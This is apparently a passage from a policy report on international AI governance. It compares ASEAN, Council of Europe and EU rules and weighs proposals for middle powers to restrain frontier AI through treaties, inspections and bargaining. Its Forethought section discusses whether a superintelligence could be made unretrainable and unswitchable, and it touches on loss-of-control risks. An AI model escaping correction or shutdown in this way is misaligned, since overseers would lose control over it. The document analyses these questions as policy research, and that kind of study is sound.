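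An agreement limited to members' own forces and land territory would not restrict foreign navies at sea, so it would avoid the dispute over exclusive economic zones that has helped keep the nuclear powers out of the Bangkok Treaty's protocol. It could take effect without any outside signature, but it would not cover the foreign drones most likely to be used in fighting in the South China Sea.

Agreement among the members would be harder to reach than in 1995. None had nuclear weapons then, so each gave up only the option of acquiring them. But several are now expanding their drone forces, and Myanmar's army has used armed drones in its civil war. The Philippines is the only one of ASEAN's eleven members on Stop Killer Robots' list of co-sponsors of the 2025 resolution. The defence ministers' statement is probably close to what all eleven would accept now.

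Compliance would also be hard to check. The Bangkok Treaty relies on IAEA inspectors, who can measure nuclear material. No comparable agency exists for weapons software, and an update could allow a drone that needed a person's approval for each strike to attack without it. Members could require contracts to keep a human decision in the system and require their armies to record each strike. Those records would help after an incident only if the army that carried out the strike handed them over.

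A time limit has advantages for a technology that changes so quickly. Cautious governments may accept a five-year promise more readily than a permanent one, and the expiry date would force them to revise outdated definitions. But if renewal needs consensus, one member could end the agreement for everyone by refusing. The drafters could avoid this by having the agreement continue automatically for every member that does not withdraw.

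The most workable version would start with a few willing members, as Latin America's nuclear treaty did, and let others join later. Its direct effect would be small if the first members had no such weapons and no plans to buy them. It could still give the region a tested definition and a text to take to Geneva before the experts finish in 2028. But without the region's main drone buyers, it would have the same weakness the haze agreement had without Indonesia.

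## Regional rules on AI in Southeast Asia and Europe

On 14 November 2026, ASEAN's members signed a binding agreement on digital trade that also covers civilian AI, but ASEAN has no agreement on lethal AI. European governments had already gone further in 2024. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature that year. The European Union also passed a law that places duties directly on the companies that build general-purpose models, and it is the only one of the three organisations that can fine an American or Chinese developer.

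### ASEAN's voluntary guides

ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed a Guide on AI Governance and Ethics in February 2024. It offers voluntary advice to companies and public bodies that develop or use AI. Its seven principles include transparency, fairness and accountability. To apply them, the guide suggests that organisations make someone responsible for each system, check its data, test it and tell users how it works. It also recommends closer human supervision when a system's mistakes could do more harm. For example, a shop's product recommendations can run unattended, but a doctor should make the final decision about a diagnosis.

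Much of ASEAN's advice on AI comes from a framework that Singapore had already published for its own companies. European officials encouraged Asian governments to adopt binding rules like the EU's, but ASEAN preferred a lighter approach, as The Star's *Southeast Asia eyes hands-off AI rules, defying EU ambitions* (2023) reported.

In January 2025 the ministers added a supplement on generative AI, which covers risks such as convincing but false answers, deepfakes, leaks of confidential information and copyright infringement. That October, ASEAN's leaders declared that they would set up an AI safety network to share research and expertise. The declaration cannot oblige developers to hand over models for testing. Singapore has had an AI safety institute since 2024, but most members have little testing capacity to share.

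### The Digital Economy Framework Agreement

In Manila, ministers signed ASEAN's first standalone, legally binding agreement on the digital economy. It sets common rules on digital trade, data flows, electronic payments, cybersecurity and AI (Cepeda, 2026, *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement*). It takes effect 180 days after signing, in mid-May 2027, and replaces a 2019 agreement on electronic commerce. Members that are ready can start a project together while the others join later. Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, said this would free ASEAN from moving at the pace of its slowest member.

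The ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, predicted in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) that the ASEAN agreement would require shared AI testing facilities and common safeguards for "high-impact" models. Such safeguards could have required developers to change their models. In *Newly inked ASEAN agreement promises 'more seamless, secure, interconnected' digital market*, Nuval (2026) describes the signed agreement in much milder terms, listing AI among the emerging technologies that members plan to use to promote innovation and prepare their economies for change.

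The governments had still not published the text the day after the signing, when two Philippine labour groups demanded its release (Damicog, 2026, *Labor groups slam lack of transparency of DEFA signing*). Civil society groups had made the same demand in September (Liang, 2026, *Civil society groups question ASEAN’s digital economy pact*). The wording on AI was therefore still unknown, but an earlier agreement gives some idea of what to expect. In 2020 Singapore, Chile and New Zealand agreed only to "endeavour to promote" ethical frameworks for AI, a commitment that a government could hardly breach if it made any effort.

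One of the labour groups, Sentro, wants the Philippine Senate to vote on the agreement. It fears that the country could lose some of its freedom to regulate powerful technology companies. This concern is reasonable because trade agreements bind governments and often limit what they can demand of foreign firms. Many digital trade agreements stop governments from requiring a company to reveal its source code before it can sell a product, usually with exceptions for investigations. If ASEAN's agreement contains such a rule, that rule could affect AI oversight more than the AI clause does.

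Breaching the AI clause may have few consequences. ASEAN's economic agreements normally fall under a procedure in which a panel hears one government's complaint against another. If the losing government does not comply, the other can eventually withdraw trade benefits from it. ASEAN set up this procedure in 2004 and revised it in 2019, but no member is known to have used it. Even if the procedure covers the AI clause, a panel would find little to enforce in a promise to cooperate, and no government could use the procedure against an AI company.

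### The American and Chinese groupings

While ASEAN was negotiating its agreement, the United States and China each tried to draw other countries into its own group. The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals and chips to data centres. Singapore joined at the start. Pax Silica mainly concerns who supplies the technology and who can buy it, rather than how developers make their models safe.

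China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, to be headquartered in Shanghai. He presented it as a way to share AI more widely and help developing countries build their own capacity. This would appeal to ASEAN's poorer members, which need computing power and training more urgently than rules for frontier developers. The organization would also give China, a technology holder, a leading part in deciding what international cooperation on AI covers.

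A country could in principle join both groups, though the State Department's draft letter would bar Pax Silica's members from joining conflicting initiatives. In a trade agreement signed with the United States in October 2025, Malaysia also promised to consult Washington before making certain digital trade agreements with other countries. If ASEAN members accept different conditions in return for chips or investment, they will find it harder to agree on strict AI rules of their own.

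American companies are also trying to influence those rules. In a discussion paper, the US-ASEAN Business Council (2026) called for "risk-based" and "interoperable" frameworks and proposed an AI summit between the United States and ASEAN. Interoperable rules let a company use much the same paperwork in several countries. That could help small ASEAN firms sell abroad, but interoperability also favours rules that the largest American suppliers already meet.

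### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, which is separate from the European Union, has a Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. It requires governments to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when AI is used. They must make sure that people can challenge harmful decisions, that AI systems are assessed for risks, and that an independent body oversees compliance. They must also consider whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban.

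The United States was one of the eleven non-member states that helped to negotiate the convention, so the main home of frontier AI could influence the text before deciding whether to join. It opposed applying the convention automatically to private companies. Britain, Canada and Japan also favoured flexibility, while the European Commission wanted private companies covered. The compromise, in Article 3, treats public bodies and companies differently:

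- **Public authorities:** The convention's duties apply to their use of AI, and to companies acting on their behalf.
- **Other companies:** Each government can apply the same duties to them or address the risks through "other appropriate measures". It must declare which option it has chosen.

A government could therefore join without creating new duties for frontier developers, as long as it could defend its other measures as adequate. The convention also excludes national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, though those activities must still respect international law. Research on systems not yet in use is mostly exempt too, unless testing could interfere with people's rights. These exceptions leave out many of the most important decisions about frontier models, including how companies train them and how armies and intelligence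 services use them.

The Council of Europe's AI convention relies on reports and discussion for enforcement. Each party must report on its implementation within two years of joining, and the parties meet to review how the convention is working. They settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. No court has jurisdiction over the convention itself, though people in Council of Europe states can take human rights complaints about AI to the European Court of Human Rights.

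The United States, Britain and the EU were among those that signed the convention in September 2024, and Canada, Japan and Switzerland followed in early 2025. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from Council of Europe members. A year after it opened for signature, no signatory had ratified it. American ratification looks unlikely, since the Trump administration told the United Nations in September 2025 that it rejected centralised international control of AI.

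The Council of Europe's negotiators may have weakened their AI convention to suit the United States, which will not join. Latin America's nuclear treaty avoided this problem with separate protocols for outside powers. The Council could have done something similar by making the duties on companies compulsory in the main treaty and offering the United States a narrower agreement. But Britain, Canada and Japan also wanted flexibility, so they might not have joined a stricter treaty either.

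The choice of negotiators also limited the convention's reach. Schwab and colleagues note that Cameroon and Ghana joined the Council of Europe's AI committee as observers only in 2025, after the text was final. African governments can still seek to join the convention but had no chance to shape it.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU can pass laws without every member's agreement. Most proposals need a majority in the European Parliament and a qualified majority of governments, which means at least 55 per cent of member states that together have at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. The law then applies throughout the EU, even in countries whose governments voted against it.

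This voting rule affected the negotiations over general-purpose models. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for these models and proposed codes of conduct instead. The three countries had nearly half the EU's population, but blocking a law also takes at least four states, so they needed another ally. Under ASEAN's consensus rule, any one of them could have stopped the law. They eventually accepted binding duties, with stricter ones only for the most powerful models, and all the EU governments approved the final text in May 2024.

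The AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based. Since August 2025 developers have had to do the following:

1. Keep technical records for regulators and give the firms that build on the model enough information to use it properly.
2. Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.
3. Appoint a representative in the EU if they are based elsewhere.

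Most developers of free, open-weight models are exempt from the duties about records and representatives, but the exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold for a frontier model. The developer of such a model must notify the Commission, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce any serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

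A year later, on 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine companies that breach these duties. A fine can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand information, evaluate a model itself and, if necessary, order the company to restrict or withdraw it. For a large developer, losing the European market could cost far more than a fine.

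#### What the EU delayed

In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. In November the Commission proposed a delay, mainly for high-risk uses such as software that sorts job applications, because the technical standards were not ready. In May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member governments agreed on new dates and on a ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent.

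| Rules | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for new general-purpose models | 2 Aug 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines for developers of these models | 2 Aug 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties for models on sale before August 2025 | 2 Aug 2027 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 Aug 2026 | 2 Dec 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as toys | 2 Aug 2027 | 2 Aug 2028 |

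The delays therefore mostly helped companies that use AI or build it into products. The duties on frontier developers stayed in place, even though those developers had more money for lobbying. One reason may be that these duties affect only a few firms, most of them foreign, while the high-risk rules affect employers, banks and manufacturers across Europe.

#### How foreign developers responded

In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that explains how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act. It covers transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter requires companies to state in advance what level of risk they would accept, assess each new model against that level, and send the results to the EU's AI Office. They must report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

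Signing the code is voluntary, but following it is an accepted way for a company to show that it complies with the Act, and companies that refuse must show this by other means. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed within weeks. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. None of the leading Chinese developers was on the first list of signatories.

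The signatures show that the EU market was valuable enough for most American developers to accept outside supervision. They are weaker evidence that the EU changed how companies build models, because several signatories had already published similar safety policies. Christoph doubts that the Act will influence products outside Europe, but makes a partial exception for frontier models. According to Schwab and colleagues, he accepts that safety requirements may eventually force changes to a model itself, but thinks the EU can shape practice only if it specifies those requirements early enough.

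Some companies have kept products out of Europe. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU a model that could interpret images, citing unpredictable regulation. Meta was then complaining mainly about data protection rules rather than the AI Act. Still, the case shows that even a market of about 450 million people can lose access to a model.

The American government poses a larger problem. In the driftnet dispute, the United States threatened to close its market to Japanese fish. The EU is using its market similarly, but most of the companies it wants to influence are American, and the United States can retaliate. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. Leicht, a critic whose argument Schwab and colleagues set out to test, considers enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile and advises middle powers to focus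 instead on how people use AI. The first large fine against an American developer would be a much harder test of the Act than the signatures were.

### Rules in twenty jurisdictions

Schwab and colleagues wanted to know how many other governments had rules like the EU's. In June and July 2026, five researchers examined laws, guidance, strategies and draft legislation from nineteen countries and territories and the EU. They looked for provisions in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, testing models and checking claims about them, banning or monitoring dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents.

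They used AI to help extract provisions from official texts and asked outside experts to check the results. If a complete search found nothing in one of the four areas, they recorded a confirmed absence, to distinguish gaps in the law from gaps in the research. They left out defence, court rulings and most voluntary promises by companies.

Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three areas, and eleven had provisions in all four. But only five had more than one provision in every area, and only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law. Three-quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI, so it may be unclear how they apply to it. No jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models.

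Most governments had assigned AI oversight to existing regulators. Four in five of the bodies responsible had mandates older than general-purpose AI, such as supervising banks or protecting consumers. Bans on particular uses of AI were nearly four times as common as bans on particular capabilities. A regulator enforcing a ban on fraud, for example, usually has to wait until someone misuses a model, whereas a ban on a dangerous capability could lead to testing before release.

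The sample lists France and Germany separately from the EU, though the AI Act applies in both, so the twenty cases are not all independent. The researchers generally counted each section of a legal text as one provision, which gives a long voluntary guide more weight than a short law. They also chose countries partly for the languages they could read. Singapore is the only ASEAN member in the sample, so the figures do not show how common binding rules are in Southeast Asia. Viet Nam, which the sample omits, passed an AI law in December 2025.

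None of this does much to weaken the finding about evaluation duties, because that finding depends on whether such a duty exists rather than on how the researchers counted. Schwab and colleagues conclude that governments can close many gaps in their own laws without waiting for an international agreement on which capabilities to ban.

### Voluntary or binding rules

The case for voluntary rules is strongest where governments have very different resources. ERIA's *Harnessing AI for ASEAN's Future* found that only six ASEAN members had explicit AI strategies. OECD's *Transitioning ASEAN towards the AI era* points to a lack of data regulation in Cambodia, Myanmar and Laos. A government without a data protection authority could hardly supervise a frontier developer, but it can endorse a guide and use it to train officials. JETRO's *ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement Substantially Concluded*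 (2025) expects some members to progress faster than others even on the digital agreement.

Voluntary rules are also quicker to write and much easier to correct. ASEAN's ministers endorsed their guide about a year after deciding to produce one, while negotiations on the digital agreement lasted from September 2023 to May 2026. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, with no rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added those rules during the negotiations, and they took effect more than four years after the proposal.

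Companies can ignore voluntary rules when following them is expensive. A non-binding recommendation was enough to get Chilean chatbots to identify themselves as AI, but that change cost companies very little. Delaying a profitable model for more safety tests would cost far more, and competitors could gain from the delay. A binding rule that applies to all competing companies reduces that problem. Modern Diplomacy's *From Soft Law to Hard Rules* (2026) urges the Philippines to lead a push for binding AI rules in ASEAN.

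The EU's code of practice shows that a government can combine voluntary guidance with binding law. Companies choose whether to sign the code, and the Commission can update it more easily than it can change a law, but companies must comply with the AI Act either way. ASEAN's guides are not backed by a law of this kind.

ASEAN would struggle to copy the EU's AI Act, because it cannot pass laws that bind its members by majority vote and has no regulator to enforce them. Its members could more easily require large developers to share the safety reports they already prepare for the EU. This would add little work for developers, so they would have less reason to withdraw from the region, and it would give officials in smaller countries information they could not produce themselves. ASEAN members would still depend on the EU to keep requiring the reports.

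## Proposals for non-frontier states to limit frontier AI

The European Union can fine companies that break its rules in Europe, but it cannot decide whether companies in the United States or China try to build superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks). Some AI safety researchers want other states to help stop those attempts. Others consider this hopeless and advise governments to strengthen their own position or bargain for access to the models.

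### A middle-power agreement without the superpowers

Under the most ambitious plan, middle powers would sign a binding agreement against superintelligence without waiting for the United States or China. Leicht's *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* attributes the plan to the safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI.

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, an earlier paper by the same authors, explains the reasoning. Middle powers have little chance of winning a race to superintelligence, and none can stop the superpowers alone. They could ally themselves with one superpower and hope that it wins, a strategy the paper calls "Vassal's Wager". But for this to work, the ally would also have to keep control of its AI, avoid a devastating war and respect its partners' independence once it no longer needed them.

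The agreement would instead combine four measures:

1. Members control exports of AI hardware and software to countries outside the agreement, and restrict imports of AI services from them.
2. Penalties grow as a country's research becomes more dangerous. They start with tighter export controls and go through sanctions and embargoes to complete economic isolation.
3. The agreement ties each penalty to a red line, and all members impose it together. Outsiders know what to expect, and any retaliation falls on the whole group.
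4. In extreme cases, members may treat dangerous research as equivalent to an imminent armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

Members would also join an inspection system to show that nobody was secretly building superintelligence.

The agreement would take effect once its signatories accounted for at least 20 per cent of the world's economic output and 20 per cent of its population. The EU and Japan could roughly meet the economic condition alone. But the EU, Japan, Britain, South Korea, Canada and Australia together have only about 9 per cent of the world's people, so India or several other very populous countries would also have to join.

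The proposal predicts that the trade restrictions will attract more members as the group grows. Eventually, either superpower could badly weaken the other by joining, and the last one outside would face isolation. The proposal calls for governments to start early, because a superpower that believed superintelligence was close might accept almost any economic loss to build it first.

Washington could break up such a coalition by dealing with its members one at a time, offering one government chips and threatening another's security guarantees, so that leaving early became more attractive than staying. The proposal acknowledges that its first version does not address this, and suggests very heavy penalties for defectors. It relies more on members' conviction, arguing that a government would be hard to tempt if that government expected even a successful American superintelligence to end its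 independence.

Leicht calls the plan admirably honest about what stopping the superpowers would take, but also "an all-in strategy with no off-ramps". Penalties for defectors would not help much, because the remaining members would have to impose them while under the same American pressure. Many of the states with the most useful supplies already have ties to Washington. Japan, South Korea and the EU are among the 24 signatories of Pax Silica, the American supply-chain group, according to Brookings. In the driftnet dispute, the trade threats that worked came from the United States, which this agreement would target.

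### A treaty led by the United States and China

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction, proposes an international agreement led by the United States and China. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that an American pause alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A joint pause without worldwide enforcement might last a couple of years before another country caught up. Nearly every other state would therefore need to join.

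The draft bans any training run that uses more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes a model poses systemic risk. Smaller runs above 10<sup>22</sup> need approval and monitoring. Countries must also move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored facilities. MIRI's *Summary* compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university laboratory, so the treaty would affect many countries that train nothing near the frontier. It would also restrict research that could make superintelligence easier to build.

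Other members would keep access to existing AI and could use supervised chips for permitted purposes, such as medical diagnosis. Richer members would help poorer ones with technology and costs. Any member could question another's conduct, including that of the United States or China, and expect clarification within five days. Any member could also request an inspection at short notice.

In return, members would enforce the limits on training and research at home, and forbid their citizens from helping with banned research anywhere. They would also agree not to retaliate if another member sabotaged or bombed an illegal project as a last resort. A member that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and help neutralise its large chip clusters. States that never joined would lose access to AI chips and could face sanctions. MIRI expects small countries to hesitate over the cost of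 monitoring, which would be large relative to their economies.

The proposed treaty would give its members very unequal power. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would decide by consensus. It could invite other states to its debates or eventually admit them as members. Inspections would need the council's consensus, so either superpower could block an inspection of its own sites. Under the Bangkok Treaty, by contrast, a state under suspicion takes no part in the decision to inspect it. The two superpowers could still check on each other through their own intelligence services, which would receive everything the new treaty's technical body learned. Most other members would have no comparable means of checking either superpower.

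*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) asks whether inspectors could verify a ban and whether states would accept the monitoring. Scher and colleagues answer that frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which governments can locate and count. They concede that neither superpower was worried enough to agree in 2025, so they propose starting with smaller steps, including a joint promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure. Later, the two superpowers would warn each other of major training runs and test verification methods together.

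Waiting makes the treaty harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that held over the past year, a training run at the draft treaty's limit could now produce a model that would have needed about three times as much computing in late 2025. The proposed research restrictions are meant to slow this trend, but laboratories are much harder to monitor than data centres.

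### Leicht's case for national interests

Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment in Washington, thinks middle powers should stop trying to control how American and Chinese companies develop AI. He regards the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice as an effective tool, but expects developers to enlist the US government against any requirement that becomes burdensome. He sees even less hope in a UN call for "red lines", because the UN has no real power over a major state that refuses.

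He thinks foreign regulation worked better when few politicians were paying attention. EU officials could build up data protection rules quietly, and companies adapted before strong opposition formed. AI is now a prominent political issue, and the US government watches closely for foreign rules that affect American companies. Campaigning for such rules also makes American politicians more suspicious of AI safety, and middle powers would have to use scarce influence for benefits that go mostly to the rest of the world.

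He wants them to spend it on protection at home. Criminals will use AI against badly prepared rich countries, so their governments should invest in defences, perhaps as part of Europe's rearmament. They also need an economic plan. If AI moves income from local workers to American companies, the United States can tax those companies and redistribute the money, but a middle power may have little left to tax.

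Supporters of a ban could reply that survival matters more than any other national interest, and that better cyber defences and economic plans would not protect a country from a superintelligence that could kill everyone. Leicht acknowledges that some advocates make this argument, but says nobody has made much progress in persuading governments of it. This is a good objection to the advocates' political strategy, but it does not show that the danger is small.

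He does allow that middle powers might regain influence over AI development if they first became strong enough to form a third centre of power. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that these countries can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Leicht has also suggested that allied democracies build their own frontier models, at a cost of about $500 billion over four years.

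### Supporting Washington in return for guarantees

Forethought, a research organisation, doubts that middle powers can catch up. It expects American companies to build superintelligence and warns that the United States could end up with almost all of the world's economic output. But the United States cannot be sure of beating China without its allies' chips and equipment, so Forethought wants those allies to trade their support for guarantees.

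Its plan has two stages. Middle powers first try to stay economically and militarily useful. They ask to buy frontier AI on the same terms as American companies and to get comparable access for their armed forces. In return, they host secure data centres, invest in AI companies and support American foreign policy. This stage could be enough by itself, because much of the value from AI may go to the owners of factories and expertise, most of which are outside the United States.

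The United Arab Emirates made a similar bargain in 2025, when it offered money and energy for data centres and gained access to advanced American chips. Few other countries have as much money or energy to spare.

If the United States refused access, the middle powers would threaten to sell chips and chip-making equipment to China instead. The Dutch government could not easily carry out this threat because ASML depends on American technology. Later, allies could demand "kill switches" that let them destroy American data centres if the United States cut off their access.

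The second stage would apply if the United States were about to become overwhelmingly powerful. Its allies would first ask for a pause. They would also demand that American superintelligence refuse to help attack other countries or take away their sovereignty. The United States could still grow far richer than its allies but could not use the AI to conquer them.

Forethought raises the main objection to its own proposal. The promise would bind only if the United States could not retrain, switch off or replace the AI, which would mean permanently handing over military and political power. Verifying this would be more like predicting the winner of a civil war than testing software. Forethought replies that the handover would probably be gradual, and that allies can start with modest demands, such as seeing the written instructions for AI used by the US government.

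*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) also considers writing respect for sovereignty into these instructions, as one way for Washington to reassure other states. If Washington could rewrite the instructions, they would be much like the nuclear powers' promises to Latin America, which several of those powers qualified with declarations. The instructions would give allies some protection, but the least in the kind of crisis allies wanted them for.

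### Planning for different futures

The right strategy depends partly on how AI develops. Winter-Levy and two colleagues at Carnegie describe four possible worlds, based on how fast the frontier advances and how far the best models are ahead of cheap alternatives:

| | Large gap | Small gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast progress** | Chokepoint World | Transform or Die |
| **Slow progress** | Tiered Access | Adopt for Advantage |

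In Chokepoint World, one or a few companies have models that nobody else can copy, and the US government has strong reasons to restrict them. The Carnegie researchers see early signs of this in the June 2026 order against Anthropic. That month the government also stopped OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 to the public, though it later relented. The bargaining Forethought describes would matter most in this world. Leicht and Ball's emphasis on adoption makes more sense where good models are cheap and widely available.

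Brookings proposes that middle powers prepare for restrictions by jointly funding projects none can afford alone, such as large training runs and computing centres. Each country would still control how it used the results. The group would concentrate on AI for factories, hospitals, power grids and railways, where buyers may care more about who controls the system than about its price.

The plan relies heavily on public purchasing. EU authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, services and works, roughly 200 times the public money available for the EU's large computing centres. Governments would commit part of their purchasing to the group's products, and European, Japanese and South Korean suppliers could compete in one another's markets. Members would receive access in proportion to what they contributed. A supermajority would decide how to divide major resources, so no single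 government could block a decision.

Brookings estimates the cost at several hundred billion dollars over several years, but the most plausible public funds would supply only tens of billions. Purchasing commitments could narrow the gap by redirecting money that governments already spend, but the effort would still depend on American chips. Noetra, the Japanese project that Brookings proposes building on, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors, which the US government could restrict.

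Brookings also expects the United States to discourage governments from joining by threatening to cut off their chips or by using security relationships. It therefore advises these governments not to threaten to withhold their own supplies. The middle-power agreement and Forethought's plan both depend on that threat. Pooled capacity would make a chip cutoff less damaging, but it would not limit what American or Chinese companies build.

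### What middle powers did in 2026

Governments have taken much smaller steps than the treaty plans require. In October, a group of Canadian foreign-policy experts urged Canada and the EU to outline a Middle Power Charter at their summit in Montreal, as Tapscott (2026) reports in *Middle Powers in the New Technology Order*. Under the charter, democracies would work together to defend their independence and cooperate on essential technologies. Tapscott wants it to cover global AI governance too.

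Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, then visited Berlin to discuss AI sovereignty and closer cooperation with Europe (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Minister Solomon concludes visit to Germany to advance Canada’s international AI partnerships*, 2026). In *Canada's AI Playbook* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026), Canada's UN ambassador, David Lametti, explains why his country has chosen domestic capacity, targeted laws and coalitions on particular issues over a comprehensive AI law. This strategy is closer to the Brookings approach than to a treaty against superintelligence.

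On 9 November, Canada, France, the Netherlands, Norway, Finland and Bahrain signed a declaration in support of the Paris call for AI safety and security. Ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, joined them. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits the signatories to a common framework for testing frontier models and managing risks such as loss of control. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format.

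The declaration shows that middle powers can get commitments from leading American developers without the US government's signature. But Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers were not on the list. The companies also promised to follow safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise. That wording does not settle whether an American developer should follow French standards if Washington objects.

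The United Nations offers a forum to countries that smaller groups leave out. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 independent experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, whose first session is planned for Geneva in July 2026. It appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel can give small states an assessment that does not come from a developer, but it cannot recommend particular policies, and the Dialogue cannot make binding rules.

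China launched its own group, the World AI Cooperation Organization, in July 2026 with 29 founding members. Kazakhstan joined it and also signed the Pax Silica declaration, according to Brookings, so at least one government was unwilling to choose between the two groups.

### What the United States and China agreed

In late September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

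The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). That same month, American diplomats in Geneva helped block negotiations on a binding treaty about autonomous weapons.

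The incident channel resembles an early step in MIRI's staged plan, but neither summit is known to have produced a limit on training. The United States tightened its chip restrictions on China just before the Shenzhen meeting. According to *The AI accord leaves weapons out* (Mahmood, 2026), some American policymakers want to extend the US lead to as much as two years before negotiating, hoping that China would then settle for a deal to avoid a worse one later. Mahmood doubts this, because past arms control agreements generally followed rough parity or one side's acceptance that it could not win.

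Other states had little part in these talks. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, met Xi on 17 November and, at a Pacific summit the next day, called for global oversight of AI. He proposed methods for monitoring AI and a way to share lessons from incidents. EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026) notes that Canada's account of his meeting with Xi included no mechanism or timetable.

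### Factual disputes behind the proposals

Estimates differ on how quickly the superpowers could replace foreign suppliers. The proposal for a middle-power agreement predicts that they will build domestic supply chains within a handful of years, so an embargo would have to work before then. MIRI stresses China's slow progress in copying each stage of chip production. If replacement is slow, the allies in Forethought's proposal would also have more time to bargain.

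The proposals also differ on whether middle powers could build frontier models themselves. Leicht's estimate of $500 billion assumes that they could reach the frontier by spending enough. Forethought thinks catching up with the United States would be very hard, and Brookings aims only for enough capacity to avoid subordination. None of them can yet point to a joint programme on the scale of Leicht's estimate.

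The gap between the best models and cheap alternatives is easier to measure, at least for public models. Open-weight models lag by three months, which suggests that cutting a country off from the best models would do limited damage. But if the models that American companies keep private are far ahead, the world may already be closer to Carnegie's Chokepoint World.

MIRI's draft depends on dangerous AI training continuing to need thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can count. If better methods let small clusters do the same work, inspectors would have to monitor researchers and ordinary computers, which fewer governments would accept.

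The authors also disagree about what would persuade political leaders to act. Both treaty plans need leaders who believe that superintelligence could destroy their countries, and Leicht sees little sign that campaigners can convince them. Mahmood reports that in September 2026 the heads of leading AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, called for slower frontier development. Governments may listen to them more than to campaigners, but a White House accord signed that month did not legally bind its signatories.

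## Which treaty mechanisms could work for AI

Older treaties worked by controlling what an activity physically depended on. Waste had to pass through a port, and driftnet boats needed fuel and a place to land their catch. Training the strongest AI models is similar, because companies do it in large data centres full of chips that an inspector could count. But they serve the models over the internet, and anyone can copy an open-weight model.

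| Mechanism | What it needs | What AI supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Protocols for technology holders | A promise that the holder can afford and others can check | Some cheap promises, few of them easy to check |
| Entry into force state by state | Duties that are useful before everyone joins | Many, mostly about use and reporting |
| Denial of territory | Something that has to be in a particular place | Data centres and chips, but not finished models |
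| Import consent | A known supplier and a point of entry | Both for closed models, neither for open-weight ones |
| Mutual inspection by neighbours | Similar facilities, countable material and mutual suspicion | Countable chips, but little suspicion between non-frontier states |
| Shared measurement | A common unit and data that outsiders can check | Several possible units, with companies controlling most of the data |
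| National law that reaches foreign companies | Customers, assets or supplies within the state's reach | A strong hold for the United States and the EU, a weak one for small states |

### Protocols and gradual entry into force

Nuclear powers mostly signed regional protocols when the promises matched what they already intended to do. An AI protocol could include promises that are similarly easy to keep, such as not using AI to attack members' hospitals and power grids, or warning members before releasing a model with new hacking abilities. Neither would slow American or Chinese development. A promise to limit training would require a much greater sacrifice, and the nuclear-free zones offer no example of a nuclear power giving up something it still wanted.

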